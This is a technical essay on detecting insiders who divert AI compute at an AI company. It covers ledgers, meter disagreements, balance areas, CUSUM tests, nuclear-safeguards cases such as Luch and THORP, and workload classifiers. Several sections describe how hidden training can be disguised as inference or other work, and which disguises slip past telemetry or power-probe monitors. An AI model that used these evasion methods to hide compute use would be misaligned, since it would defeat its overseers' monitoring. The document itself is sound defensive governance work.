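These three causes account for 4,416 hours and leave 384, equivalent to two eight-chip machines running for 24 hours. Whether 384 hours is a warning or noise depends on how much the remainder normally varies. Staff should move the explained hours to the correct entries and keep the original figures visible. They should also require a record for every explanation, because "probably maintenance" could cover any loss.

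Very large training runs make such gaps more common. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's report of hundreds of unexpected interruptions, most of them caused by hardware, while it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. If a restart left all those GPUs out of the records for five minutes, the ledger would be missing 1,333 accelerator-hours.

### Meters that can disagree

A ledger built from a single source repeats that source's errors. Schedulers, chip counters, power meters, network equipment and cloud invoices measure different things, so a diversion that doesn't appear in one record may appear in another.

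The scheduler records which jobs had permission to use which chips. It doesn't measure what happened on those chips, and it may have no record of a program that someone started without it.

**Chip counters** measure activity directly, but similar-sounding counters can give very different readings. The figure in nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard monitoring command, shows how often anything was running on the chip. Sheinberg and colleagues found that it could read 100 percent when only one of a chip's 108 processing units was busy. A finer counter called SM Active measures how much of the time those units are working, and Tensor Active does the same for the circuits that handle most of the arithmetic in AI training. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* defines both. The nvidia-smi figure is useful for spotting unrecorded activity, and the other two help show how much work took place.

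NVIDIA joined these counters to Slurm's job records so its staff could see which job caused the activity on each chip. Chips can also report which programs have used them, but only if the monitoring software has full administrative rights or someone has switched the feature on beforehand. Switching it on after an alarm won't show which programs ran earlier.

**Power meters** in the building do not depend on software running on the machines, and a different team can look after them, but they are imprecise. Suppose a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100. If the 4,800 unaccounted hours were busy instead of idle, they would add 2,880 kilowatt-hours, or about 2 percent of the chips' consumption that day. A change of about 13 watts in the average draw of chips on approved jobs would hide the difference. A meter on each rack works much better, because a supposedly idle rack that draws seven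 times its expected power is easy to notice.

**Network meters** can show when machines are working together. The multi-GPU jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues examined exchanged data in regular bursts. Similar bursts between machines that share no job warrant investigation. Small jobs leave much less of a trace, and 95 percent of the jobs at Princeton requested only one GPU.

**Cloud invoices** come from the provider's meter, which the customer's employees normally can't edit. Staff can match each charge to an approved project and check where the rented machines were. One warning sign listed in MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), part of a catalogue of attack methods, is unauthorised machines in regions that a company does not use or monitor. A monthly invoice may arrive weeks after a diversion, so the provider's daily usage records are more useful for stopping one in progress.

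| Disagreement | Innocent explanations | Possible diversion | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips busy, scheduler shows them idle | Hardware tests, lost job record | Work started outside the scheduler | Test log, list of programs on the chip |
| Scheduler charges a job, chips idle | Stuck job, forgotten session, slow data loading | Someone is holding chips for an unapproved use | Job output, explanation from the job's owner |
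| Machine out of service, power use high | Repair test | Someone is using a machine withdrawn from the accounts | Repair ticket, rack meter |
| Chip counters low, power use high | Faulty sensor, other equipment on the same meter | Someone has altered or disabled the counters | Second power meter, monitoring log |
| Regular traffic, no shared job | Storage copying, network tests | Unrecorded job across several machines | Network switch log, maintenance schedule |
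| Invoice higher than approved use | Price change, forgotten rental | Unauthorised rented machines | Provider's log of who created them |

The clearest warning is a chip that is busy while the scheduler lists it as idle, because someone is using capacity that is not charged to any job. Chips that are charged to a job but sit idle are far more common. In Sheinberg and colleagues' data, 2.82 percent of reserved GPU time belonged to jobs that never used their GPUs. NVIDIA reduced its idle waste from about 5.5 percent to 1 percent, partly by ending inactive jobs automatically. If 5.5 percent of the charged hours in the worked example were idle, the idle time would be 11,880 hours, more than twice the unaccounted difference.

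Idle chips warrant questions sooner in a large training run than in a one-machine experiment, because idleness is more unusual in large jobs. On *SAKURAONE* (2026), a cluster used to develop language models, jobs on 17 to 32 machines had a median utilisation of 98.4 percent, but small jobs spent most of their time at low utilisation.

### Balance areas

If 384 hours are missing from a 10,000-chip cluster's accounts, the total gives an investigator little idea where to look. Nuclear plants narrow the search for missing material by dividing the site into material balance areas. Under the IAEA's definition, staff must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and count what is inside it. The areas should be small enough to show where a loss happened. Each item belongs to only one area, and preferably one person is responsible for it. That responsibility passes to someone else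 when the item moves.

A company could divide its cluster in the same way, by rack, by row or by section of the network. If it had 25 areas of 400 chips, each area would have 9,600 accelerator-hours a day. If all 384 missing hours came from one area, they would be 4 percent of that area's capacity, but only 0.16 percent of the whole cluster's. An investigator could then search 50 eight-chip machines instead of 1,250.

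Small areas also make urgent checks quicker. After a break-in, the IAEA allows a plant to count only the affected room. A compute operator can similarly stop new jobs from starting in one area and compare the programs running there with the scheduler's list, while the rest of the cluster keeps running.

Keeping a separate ledger for each area takes more work. A large job may run across many areas, so staff have to divide its hours among them according to the machines it used, and moving a chip between areas requires an entry in two ledgers. Separate ledgers also help less when the loss is spread across the cluster. One diverted chip in every area would be only 0.25 percent of each area's capacity, so the company still needs a total for the whole cluster and running totals over longer periods.

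Dividing the accounts by physical area is best for locating hours that nobody has charged, but a second division by project is more useful for charged hours. Meta's clusters limit how many GPUs each group can use based on its project's allocation. A company can compare such limits with the hours each project used.

### Accounts and keys without owners

Every charged hour of computing can be traced to an account, but that account may not belong to a current employee. An orphaned account still works even though its owner has left or is unknown. Keys, the credentials that let programs log in without a password, can also be orphaned. They are harder to trace because they often belong to a project or an automated service.

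Staff compare the personnel list, including contractors, with every account on the scheduler and cloud services to check that each account has a current owner and a current reason for access. Each key also needs a named person responsible for it, even if only a program uses it. The personnel list has to come from outside the team that creates the accounts, because otherwise the same false entry could appear in both the list and the accounts.

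At Digital River, a monthly comparison could have exposed Joshua Armbrust's access several times before the mining started, if he used an account in his own name. If he used a shared key, the company would also have needed a record that he knew it.

The company should also compare the hours charged to each user with the dates when people left. A job that someone started before leaving may legitimately run for a while afterward. On Meta's clusters, no job can run for more than seven days. Under a similar limit, hours still being charged to someone a month after they left would need an explanation.

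SchedMD documents two behaviours of Slurm's reports that can mislead this kind of search. When an administrator moves an account to another part of the hierarchy, its earlier usage stays under the old heading, so a search under the new one misses it. And if a whole group reserves machines and leaves them idle, Slurm charges the time to the group and not to any individual. Neither is a sign of wrongdoing, but an auditor who doesn't know about them could overlook some hours or waste days looking for others.

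### Charged to someone, but for what?

A ledger balances when every hour is charged to someone, whether or not the work served its stated purpose. If an insider ran a private training job on 500 of the 10,000 chips for a day and charged it to an approved project, the ledger would include 12,000 diverted chip-hours, and the unaccounted difference would not change.

Project limits help only if the extra work takes the project over its allocation. A team that is allowed 1,000 chips but normally needs 700 has 7,200 spare accelerator-hours a day, more than the unaccounted difference in the example. The ledger alone would not reveal diversion that stayed within those spare hours, even if nobody had falsified the records.

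## Statistical tests for small repeated losses and single large ones

To judge whether 384 unexplained hours on the 10,000-chip cluster is unusual, a company has to know how large the unexplained remainder usually is. Suppose that on days without diversion it averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2,400 accelerator-hours, or 1 percent of the 240,000 available. If the daily figures follow a bell curve, about two days in three fall within 2,400 hours of zero, so 384 is unremarkable.

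### Why a daily limit misses protracted diversion

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever one day's remainder exceeds a fixed limit. A common limit is three standard deviations, which here is 7,200 hours. A day without diversion has a 0.135 percent chance of exceeding that limit, so false alarms come about 741 days apart on average.

If an insider takes 48,000 hours in one day by running 2,000 chips around the clock, the loss is 20 standard deviations and the alarm goes off that night. An insider who runs 50 chips around the clock takes 1,200 hours a day, or half a standard deviation. The test then raises an alarm only on a day when ordinary errors add at least another 6,000 hours. This has a 0.62 percent chance of happening each day, so the average detection delay, the time from the first taking to the alarm, is about 161 days. By then the insider has taken about 193,000 hours, four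 times the one-day loss. One in ten such diversions would run for more than a year before the alarm.

Lowering the limit to two standard deviations would cut the delay to about 15 days, but false alarms would come every 44 days, and staff might stop taking them seriously. The test's main weakness is that it treats each day separately. A remainder of 1,200 hours is unremarkable on a single day, but an average of 1,200 over 30 days would happen by chance only about once in 325 such periods.

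### The cumulative sum test

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a test that adds up small deviations from day to day. It goes by the name of Page's test, the cumulative sum test or CUSUM. Each night the company calculates

**S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)**

and raises an alarm if S_t exceeds h. The symbols mean the following:

- **t** is the number of the day.
- **z_t** is that day's remainder, minus its usual average, divided by the standard deviation. A remainder of 2,400 hours gives a z_t of 1.
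- **k** is an allowance that the company subtracts every day, so that ordinary errors do not pile up.
- **S_t** is the running sum, and S_(t−1) is its value the night before. It starts at zero.
- **max(0, …)** replaces a negative sum with zero. Without it, a run of days with low remainders would build up a credit that a later theft could use up.
- **h** is the level at which the alarm goes off.

Suppose k is 0.25 and the remainders on four successive days are 960, 2,640, −720 and 2,160 hours. The z values are 0.4, 1.1, −0.3 and 0.9, and the sum after each day is 0.15, 1.00, 0.45 and 1.10. When the sum crosses h, the last day on which it was zero is a reasonable first guess at when the losses began.

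The choice of k depends on the size of theft the company most wants to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the standard rule of setting k at half the target shift, which detects that shift soonest, on average, for a given false-alarm interval. For a shift of 0.5, k is 0.25, and the sum tends to fall by 0.25 on a day without diversion and rise by 0.25 on a day with it. Setting h at 8.01 produces a false alarm about every 741 days, the same as the three-sigma limit, so the two tests can be compared fairly.

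An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of days to an alarm:

**Average delay ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)**

Here Δ is the average daily shift in standard deviations minus k, and b is h plus 1.166, which corrects for the sum overshooting h. With no diversion, Δ is −0.25, b is 9.176, and the formula gives 742 days. With 1,200 hours a day missing, Δ is +0.25 and the formula gives 28.8 days. The formula closely matches published values. For k = 0.5 and h = 3, R Documentation's *xcusum.arl* lists 117.4 days with no shift and 17.35 with a shift of half a standard deviation. Siegmund's formula gives 118.6 and 17.4 (in the second case Δ is zero, so the formula reduces to b²).

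| Hours taken per day | Average delay, daily limit | Average delay, CUSUM | Hours lost, daily limit | Hours lost, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 336 days | 84 days | 201,000 | 51,000 |
| 1,200 | 161 days | 29 days | 193,000 | 35,000 |
| 2,400 | 44 days | 11 days | 105,000 | 27,000 |
| 7,200 | 2 days | 3 days | 14,000 | 24,000 |
| 48,000, once | Same day | Same day | 48,000 | 48,000 |

CUSUM reduces the company's loss from the 50-chip diversion by about 159,000 chip-hours, or 18 chip-years. It makes no difference for the abrupt diversion, because a single z of 20 takes the sum past 8.01 at once. When the diversion is 7,200 chip-hours a day, the plain limit detects it slightly sooner. A company can run both tests, but it will then get a false alarm about once a year instead of once every two years.

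### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These delays assume that each day's error is independent of the last. In a real cluster, a broken usage collector may go unrepaired for three days and raise the remainder on each. If neighbouring days had a correlation of 0.3, CUSUM's false-alarm interval would, by a rough calculation, fall from two years to four or five months. The daily limit would be affected much less because it doesn't add days together. Some linked errors cancel in CUSUM's sum, though. If staff book a job that ran past midnight to the wrong day, one day's remainder rises and the next day's falls.

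Outages are another problem, because they produce large errors more often than a bell curve predicts. If the monitoring system lost the whole cluster for an hour, 10,000 hours would go missing and the sum would jump by 3.9, nearly halfway to the alarm. That increase would take about 16 days without diversion to disappear. Once staff have documented the outage, they should correct that day's figure and recalculate the sum. Resetting the sum to zero would also erase any real evidence from earlier days.

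The standard deviation also has to be right. If the company believes it is 2,880 hours when it is really 2,400, an error of 20 percent, the three-sigma limit will take an average of 1,033 days to catch the 50-chip diversion, while CUSUM will take 42. If the company underestimates it instead, false alarms will increase. An insider may even cause the error. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn, 2017) describes a hypothetical thief whose malware adds noise to a nuclear plant's accounting data, so that the uncertainty hides the missing plutonium. A sudden increase in the spread of the daily remainder therefore warrants investigation, even if the average hasn't moved.

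A single average and standard deviation may also describe the cluster badly. Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016), in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, simulated a uranium enrichment plant that filled six kinds of order, each with its own usual duration and power consumption. After 1,000 honest shipments, the plant began secretly producing a kilogram of highly enriched uranium alongside about one shipment in five. A CUSUM that fitted one bell curve to all the orders performed poorly. Of the four tests, only a CUSUM that modelled each kind of order separately and considered energy and power together detected the diversion with a reasonable delay. A compute ledger also mixes different kinds of period, such as weekdays and weekends, or weeks with and without a huge training run, so the company should calculate z separately for each.

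Yılmaz and colleagues also assumed a training period known to be free of diversion, which an AI company can't assume. If someone was already taking 1,200 hours a day while the company measured its "usual" average, that average includes the theft, z averages zero, and CUSUM will raise alarms no more often than on a cluster with no diversion. Recalculating the average every month gradually creates the same problem, because each month's losses are absorbed into the next month's average. It is safer to treat zero as the correct value for the remainder and require a documented cause for any lasting difference. A test for downward shifts is also useful, because an unexplained fall in the remainder may mean that an old diversion has just stopped.

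### Permitted losses at Luch

In 1992, Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole 1,538 grams of highly enriched uranium, carrying it home over three and a half months. He described the theft in a 1996 interview with the American television program Frontline, published under the wrong first name as *Yuri Smirnov*. The plant accepted "irretrievable losses" of around 3 percent because some uranium always spilled or went down the drain. By working neatly and gathering everything up, Smirnov could keep about 1 percent a month for himself. Camp counts 25 to 30 separate removals in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* and describes the 3 percent limit as unusually high.

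A lower limit might have helped, but probably less than it seems. Smirnov said he took material that careful work had saved from being wasted. The total loss, including both waste and theft, may therefore have stayed at its usual level. If so, a CUSUM of the difference between the books and the stock would have had no shift to detect, whatever k and h the plant had chosen. To detect the theft, someone would then have had to measure the waste, which should have contained less uranium than usual.

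The IAEA's rule against estimating a loss from the gap in the accounts therefore also covers waste. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, wrote in a 2015 commentary for its Belfer Center that Soviet plants used to write off the whole gap as waste, and that more than one American plant had done the same.

A compute cluster has permitted losses too, such as the hours allotted to idle time, restarts and hardware tests. If tests usually take 2,400 hours a day, and an administrator shortens them to 1,800 but still books 2,400, the ledger balances and 600 hours are free for private work. To find them, the company has to compare the booked hours with the test system's own log. Smirnov faced no such check. "I weighed it myself and accounted for it myself," he said. The police found the uranium only because they searched him along with some neighbours he had met at the railway station,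 whom they suspected of stealing batteries. According to PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* (2003), nobody at the plant had noticed anything missing.

### The leak at THORP

Unlike the accounts at Luch, which showed no loss, the accounts at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in England, showed a large one, but the staff didn't believe it.

The THORP plant dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. By August 2004 a pipe that fed one of its measuring tanks had begun to leak. In the plant's material accounts, a leak looks the same as protracted theft, with material leaving a little at a time and then faster. By the time a camera found the liquid on 20 April 2005, 83,000 litres had leaked, containing 160 kilograms of plutonium, according to Livens and Bodel in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. The liquid had stayed inside a sealed steel-lined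 room and injured nobody.

The plant compared the uranium and plutonium it calculated to be in the incoming fuel with the amounts it measured in the tanks. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported the results. For one early batch of work the difference was 0.59 percent, outside the normal limits of plus or minus 0.45 percent. In March 2005 it was 3 percent. An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff attributed it to the complexity of the calculation, and work continued. The difference was 3.9 percent on 13 April and 9 percent a day later. The plant shut down after a further calculation on 18 April.

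CUSUM is useful for results like the 0.59 percent, which was easy to dismiss on its own. A running sum would at least have carried it forward to the next balance. The 3 percent was more than six times the limit, so staff did not need a sophisticated test to notice it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) explains that they rejected it because they were sure that a modern plant with welded pipes could not leak. An AI company that trusts its engineers completely could dismiss an alarm about missing compute in the same way.

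Other instruments might have given an earlier warning. The level indicator at the bottom of the room produced over 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated two of them. A sample taken in August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. Livens and Bodel attribute the lack of response partly to confusion over which team was responsible.

Efforts to improve the accounts also helped to cause the leak. The measuring tanks hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh them. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) reports that from 1996 operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see whether this made the measurements more accurate. The extra swaying eventually broke the pipe.

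### How often to close the books

Nuclear engineers have worked since the 1970s on calculating material balances sooner. Under near-real-time accountancy, a plant keeps its records of stock and movements up to date and closes its balance frequently between annual inventories. If staff cannot measure the material inside running equipment, they estimate it and state how uncertain the estimate is. Several Japanese plutonium plants use the method for international inspections.

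In *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, Kikuchi (2017) argues that plants should use something similar against insiders. He argues that background checks and two-person rules are not enough, because anyone with access might steal if terrorists took their family hostage. Alarms on individual items or processes can indicate that something unusual has happened, but he considers them poor at showing how much was taken. Only frequent physical inventories produce a quantity, and he criticises the IAEA's guidance for not specifying how frequent they should be. He cites THORP as proof that accounting can find a loss.

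In his Belfer Center commentary, Bunn used the same leak to show how hard it is to detect small removals in time. He supported better accounting, but thought that only control systems such as cameras and alarms had much chance of catching a theft in progress, while accounts might confirm it days or weeks later. Evidence from THORP supports his point about speed. Livens and Bodel say that the accounting figures there could take more than a month to produce after a batch of work ended.

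Delay matters more when the theft is abrupt. Confirmation three weeks later is little use against someone who took everything in one night. But Smirnov stole for three and a half months, and at his average rate an alarm after 29 days would have stopped him when he had taken about 425 grams. The same is true of compute. In the abrupt diversion, the 48,000 hours are gone before a midnight ledger shows the loss, whereas a live alarm for chips that are busy without an approved job could save most of them. A ledger that takes 29 days to raise an alarm is still useful against the 50-chip diversion.

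Balancing accounts more often does not by itself make them good at detecting slow theft. In the worked example, a daily balance with a three-sigma limit took 161 days to catch the 50-chip diversion. If the company instead added up its remainders once every 30 days, with the limit set to give the same false-alarm interval, it would catch the diversion after about 36 days, provided the diversion began at the start of a period. This is nearly as good as CUSUM, but an abrupt diversion on the second day of the month might go unnoticed for four weeks. Kikuchi's case for frequent balances is therefore strongest when each balance also counts towards a running total.

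He also recommends smaller balance areas, which help if the thief stays in one place. Suppose the cluster's 25 areas have independent errors of equal size. Each has a standard deviation of 480 hours, so 1,200 missing hours in one area are 2.5 standard deviations instead of 0.5. The company would catch the diversion in about 12 days without a running sum, even after raising the limit to 3.87 standard deviations to keep 25 separate tests from producing 25 times as many false alarms. For a loss spread evenly over all the areas, CUSUM on the whole cluster would still work much better.

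### Where chip time differs from plutonium

Frequent balances are easy for compute because the ledger can be closed every night, or every hour, while jobs keep running. THORP had to shut down for a physical inventory, which it did at least every six months.

The size of normal errors is harder to establish. According to Burrows and colleagues, THORP derived its limits from the known accuracy of each measurement, so staff had an idea of what difference to expect before they saw any results. Errors in a compute ledger come mostly from lost records, outages and late repair tickets, and no manufacturer states an accuracy for those. The company has to estimate them from its own past records, which may include a diversion.

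Nuclear regulators also have a natural threshold, the amount of material needed to make a bomb. Smirnov said that a bomb would have taken several times the kilogram and a half he had. No comparable threshold separates a minor loss of compute from a serious one, so each company has to choose its own. Kikuchi suggests that the authorities specify the smallest theft that a nuclear plant's system must detect and the longest time that detection may take. An AI company could specify the same two numbers and use them to set k and h. The CUSUM in the worked example detects a loss of 1,200 hours a day within 30 days on average. Detecting a loss of 600 hours a day within 30 days would require accepting more frequent false alarms, using smaller areas or keeping more accurate records.

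The company should also use those numbers to decide how long to keep its detailed telemetry. Anyone investigating a CUSUM alarm will need the old records of which programs ran on which chips. If the company deletes these records after two weeks and the alarm comes on day 29 of a diversion, those from the first two weeks will already be gone.

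## Checking that approved jobs did the work they declared

Private work charged to an approved project is harder to notice than work without any job, because all the compute used is still accounted for. EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer* describes machines at Clemson University that ran at full load while no student or researcher was using them, which led staff to suspect cryptocurrency mining. Full load would not raise suspicion if a private job ran under an approved name, because those chips are scheduled to be busy.

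To check that an approved job did the work it declared, a company needs a declaration it can test. Before a large job starts, its owner can state whether the job will train a model, run one or do something else, how large the model is, how much data the job will process and which program it will use. Staff can then compare these statements with the hours charged, the chips' telemetry and the files the job produced.

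### How many hours the training should have taken

Training a language model is mostly multiplication and addition, so two declared figures give a good estimate of the work: N, the number of parameters (individual weights), and D, the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model first computes a prediction. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many, as Rahman and Tajdari explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). That makes six operations per parameter per token:

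**Operations ≈ 6 × N × D**

**Accelerator-hours ≈ 6ND ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)**

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the training achieves. The higher figures for Meta's clusters instead measured the share of time that chips had a job.

Suppose a job's owner declares that the job trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. That training needs about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Each accelerator has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and similar runs at the company have achieved between 38 and 42 percent of that. The project was charged 650,000 accelerator-hours.

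| Utilisation | Expected accelerator-hours | Excess over the expected hours |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 562,000 | 88,000 |
| 40% | 590,000 | 60,000 |
| 38% | 621,000 | 29,000 |

The run used 650,000 hours, 60,000 more than the middle estimate. Slightly slow training could account for 31,000 of the extra hours, but the other 29,000 fall outside the estimate's range of uncertainty. If the declared training used all 650,000 hours, utilization would have had to average 36.3 percent, lower than in any similar run, and the run's owner should be able to explain why.

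The same range limits what the check can detect. If the training ran at 42 percent, it needed 562,000 chip-hours. Another 59,000 hours of private work would raise the total only to what training at 38 percent needs without any diversion. Those 59,000 hours are a tenth of the run, or nearly seven chip-years. The declared training takes about 12 days on 2,000 chips, so an insider who used 50 more chips throughout would take about 15,000 hours, which could easily fall within the range. The abrupt diversion of 48,000 hours in the earlier example could also fall within it if the rest of the run was efficient enough.

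Better records of speed narrow the range. Training programs usually log how many tokens they process each second, and if the log shows a steady 41 percent, the declared training accounts for 575,000 hours. But the suspect may control the log, so staff should compare it with the chips' arithmetic counters.

The formula also leaves out the extra computation that very long inputs require and the hours spent on restarts, evaluations and failed attempts. If a model sends each token through only part of its network, N counts only the parameters the token passes through. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, needs about 2N further operations for every token generated. Staff should agree on these corrections before the run, because someone who has to explain excess compute afterwards can choose whichever correction accounts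 for it.

### Recognising a job from its measurements

Arithmetic can show that a job used too many hours, but not what the job did in the extra hours. Workload classification tries to infer the kind of work from a series of measurements, such as a chip's power draw and memory use every second. Software reduces the series to summary figures, such as the average power, how much it varies and whether it rises and falls at regular intervals. A classifier trained on labelled examples then outputs a label, such as "training" or "mining", often with a probability. Staff compare the label with the job owner's declaration.

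Operators of scientific supercomputers needed to check that jobs matched their declared purpose before AI companies did, because they grant computing time for specific research. Peisert (2010), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, fingerprinted programs by their patterns of communication and computation rather than by file name, which anyone can change. He proposed comparing each fingerprint with what the user normally runs and with the purpose the user gave when requesting time.

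Fifteen years later, names are still a problem. In *SIREN*, Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) collected similarity hashes of programs on LUMI, a large European supercomputer. These are short codes that stay alike when two program files are alike, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if a single character changes. By comparing the codes on a scale from 0 to 100, the operators could recognise a new version of a known program without reading its contents. The trial covered 13,448 jobs from 12 volunteers, so it shows only that the method works on cooperative users. A hash also identifies only the program, so an insider who ran the company's standard training program on private data would produce a perfect match.

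Telemetry comes from the running job itself. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a public test for classifiers, with 3,430 labelled training jobs covering 26 kinds of neural network. For each chip, the MIT researchers reduced about a minute of readings from seven sensors, 3,780 numbers in all, to 28 numbers that describe how the sensors vary together. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, identified the right kind of network up to 93.02 percent of the time.

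That result used readings from the middle of each job. With readings from the first minute, the same method was right only 81.80 percent of the time, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data similarly. A job on several chips also contributed several recordings, so the reported accuracy is too high if recordings from the same job appeared in both the training and test sets. According to *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025), the wider MIT collection holds over two million traces of computing work and remains one of the most detailed public collections.

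Rack-level power meters can support a cruder version of the check. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) reports that its method for identifying programs from power draw found 95 percent of the target programs, and that 97 percent of its identifications were correct. Accuracy fell as more programs shared a rack. When a pattern matched no known program, the method passed the job to a person, which suits a company that cannot list every kind of misuse in advance.

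### Hidden training in the 2026 experiments

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether they could tell if a chip was training a model, a narrower question than the one in the MIT challenge. They read nine standard counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, over 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip. Their random forest was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training and mislabelled 3.06 percent of everything else as training. Reading these counters does not slow the job and reveals nothing about the data or the weights.

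They then disguised training as other work in 20 ways over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. To simulate an insider with a new idea, they tested the classifier on disguises it had not been trained on. It caught 95.2 percent on average, or 92.2 percent when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. The lowest detection rate in that last group was 43 percent. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with at least 99.6 percent detected. A large, abrupt diversion is therefore less likely to pass as other work than a protracted one on a single chip.

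These checks assume that nobody has falsified the counter readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a cloud customer, who controls only their own programs, from an operator, who controls the whole machine and could return false readings. Inside an AI company, a researcher resembles the customer and a cluster administrator resembles the operator. Telemetry is therefore a reasonable check on researchers, but checking administrators requires readings that they cannot alter.

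One option is to measure a chip's power draw with a separate instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models left out of its training. It relied largely on a brief drop in power when the program updates the weights, which happens because memory speed limits that step.

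Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, which mixes small weight updates into long stretches of inference. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. They set the rule so that none of their recordings of honest jobs triggered it, but those recordings all came from one chip, so false alarms may be more common elsewhere.

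Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with those of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, citing 98.2 percent as its result on unfamiliar disguises. In the original study, 98.2 percent is the accuracy over all runs, and the result on unfamiliar disguises is 92.2 percent. The external probe still did better on the hardest disguise, but installing and guarding probes on 10,000 chips would be a large project. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) explores a third approach, which infers activity from timing and memory behaviour when neither the machine nor its counters can be trusted. Saleh K. presents these measurements as statistical indications that complement other controls.

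Such labels are harder to use at an AI company because reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating weights, so an approved job may look much like training disguised as inference. If a job's owner declared training, the label "training" is correct whether the model belongs to the company or to the insider. The label is most useful when the declared and actual work differ in kind, such as when a job declared as a test of a finished model is actually training a new one.

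### Mining detectors and their test data

Mining differs from AI work more than one training run differs from another, so reported detection rates are high. *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2020), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), reports separating illicit from authorised programs with over 95 percent accuracy on three generations of chips. The team had no large collection of real misuse to learn from, so it gathered publicly available programs that an illegitimate user might run (PNNL, 2020). The system referred anything unusual to a human operator.

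*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) describes a smaller test with less impressive results. Its detector looks for the high, steady chip load and memory use that mining produces. It caught eight of ten mining set-ups and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a performance benchmark that works the chip in the same steady way. The paper also summarises two studies from 2023, one with a detection rate of 99.86 percent using chip and processor readings, and the other with more than 98 percent using a magnetic sensor next to the chip.

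Much of the variation may come from how researchers test. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, trained six common classifiers on a public set of network attacks. Accuracy exceeded 99.5 percent when the test cases were drawn at random from the same data as the training cases. It fell to between 77 and 80 percent when the test set included types of attack absent from the training data. On a second data set, one classifier scored 99.996 percent, largely because the attacks had happened in blocks of time and it could identify them by their timestamps. Without the timestamp and similar clues, about 57 percent of the alarms from most of the classifiers were false.

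Neither data set includes chip telemetry or mining on cloud servers, of which no public collection exists. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on an AI company's cluster. The drop between familiar and unfamiliar cases is more informative, and Rahman and Tajdari found a similar drop with disguised training. A company that buys a detector should test it on kinds of misuse that the vendor has never seen.

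Comparing two readings from the same chip can help with unfamiliar cases because it doesn't require an example of each. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes a mining test in which the chip's reported utilisation was zero while its clocks ran near their maximum and its power draw was high. No legitimate workload in the study produced that combination.

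Monitoring network traffic remains the best-proven way to detect cryptocurrency mining. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recognises the repetitive exchange of messages between a miner and a mining pool, and probes suspected pools to confirm what they are. Over ten months on a university's internet connection, it found connections to 105 mining pools before the commercial systems on the same network blocked them. It automatically removed over 99.3 percent of its false alarms.

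### Re-running parts of the training

Neither the 6ND check nor a classifier can show whether the declared training took place in full. If an owner declares 2 trillion tokens but trains on 1.8 trillion, a tenth of the expected hours are free for other work, yet the 6ND arithmetic and the classifier's "training" label will still look right.

An auditor can check the declaration directly by re-running parts of the job. During the job, the company saves checkpoints and records the program version, the random seeds and the order of the data. The auditor picks two successive checkpoints, trains from the first on the recorded data, and compares the result with the second. If the job's owner made up part of the training record, the segments containing that part should fail to reproduce.

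In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind for governments that wanted to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights, and the developer would have to show inspectors how the training had produced them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is meant to support such proposals, but they make its use conditional on tamper-resistant hardware that regulators would have to require. A company that audits its own staff is in a better position than a foreign inspector because it already owns the code, the data and the checkpoints.

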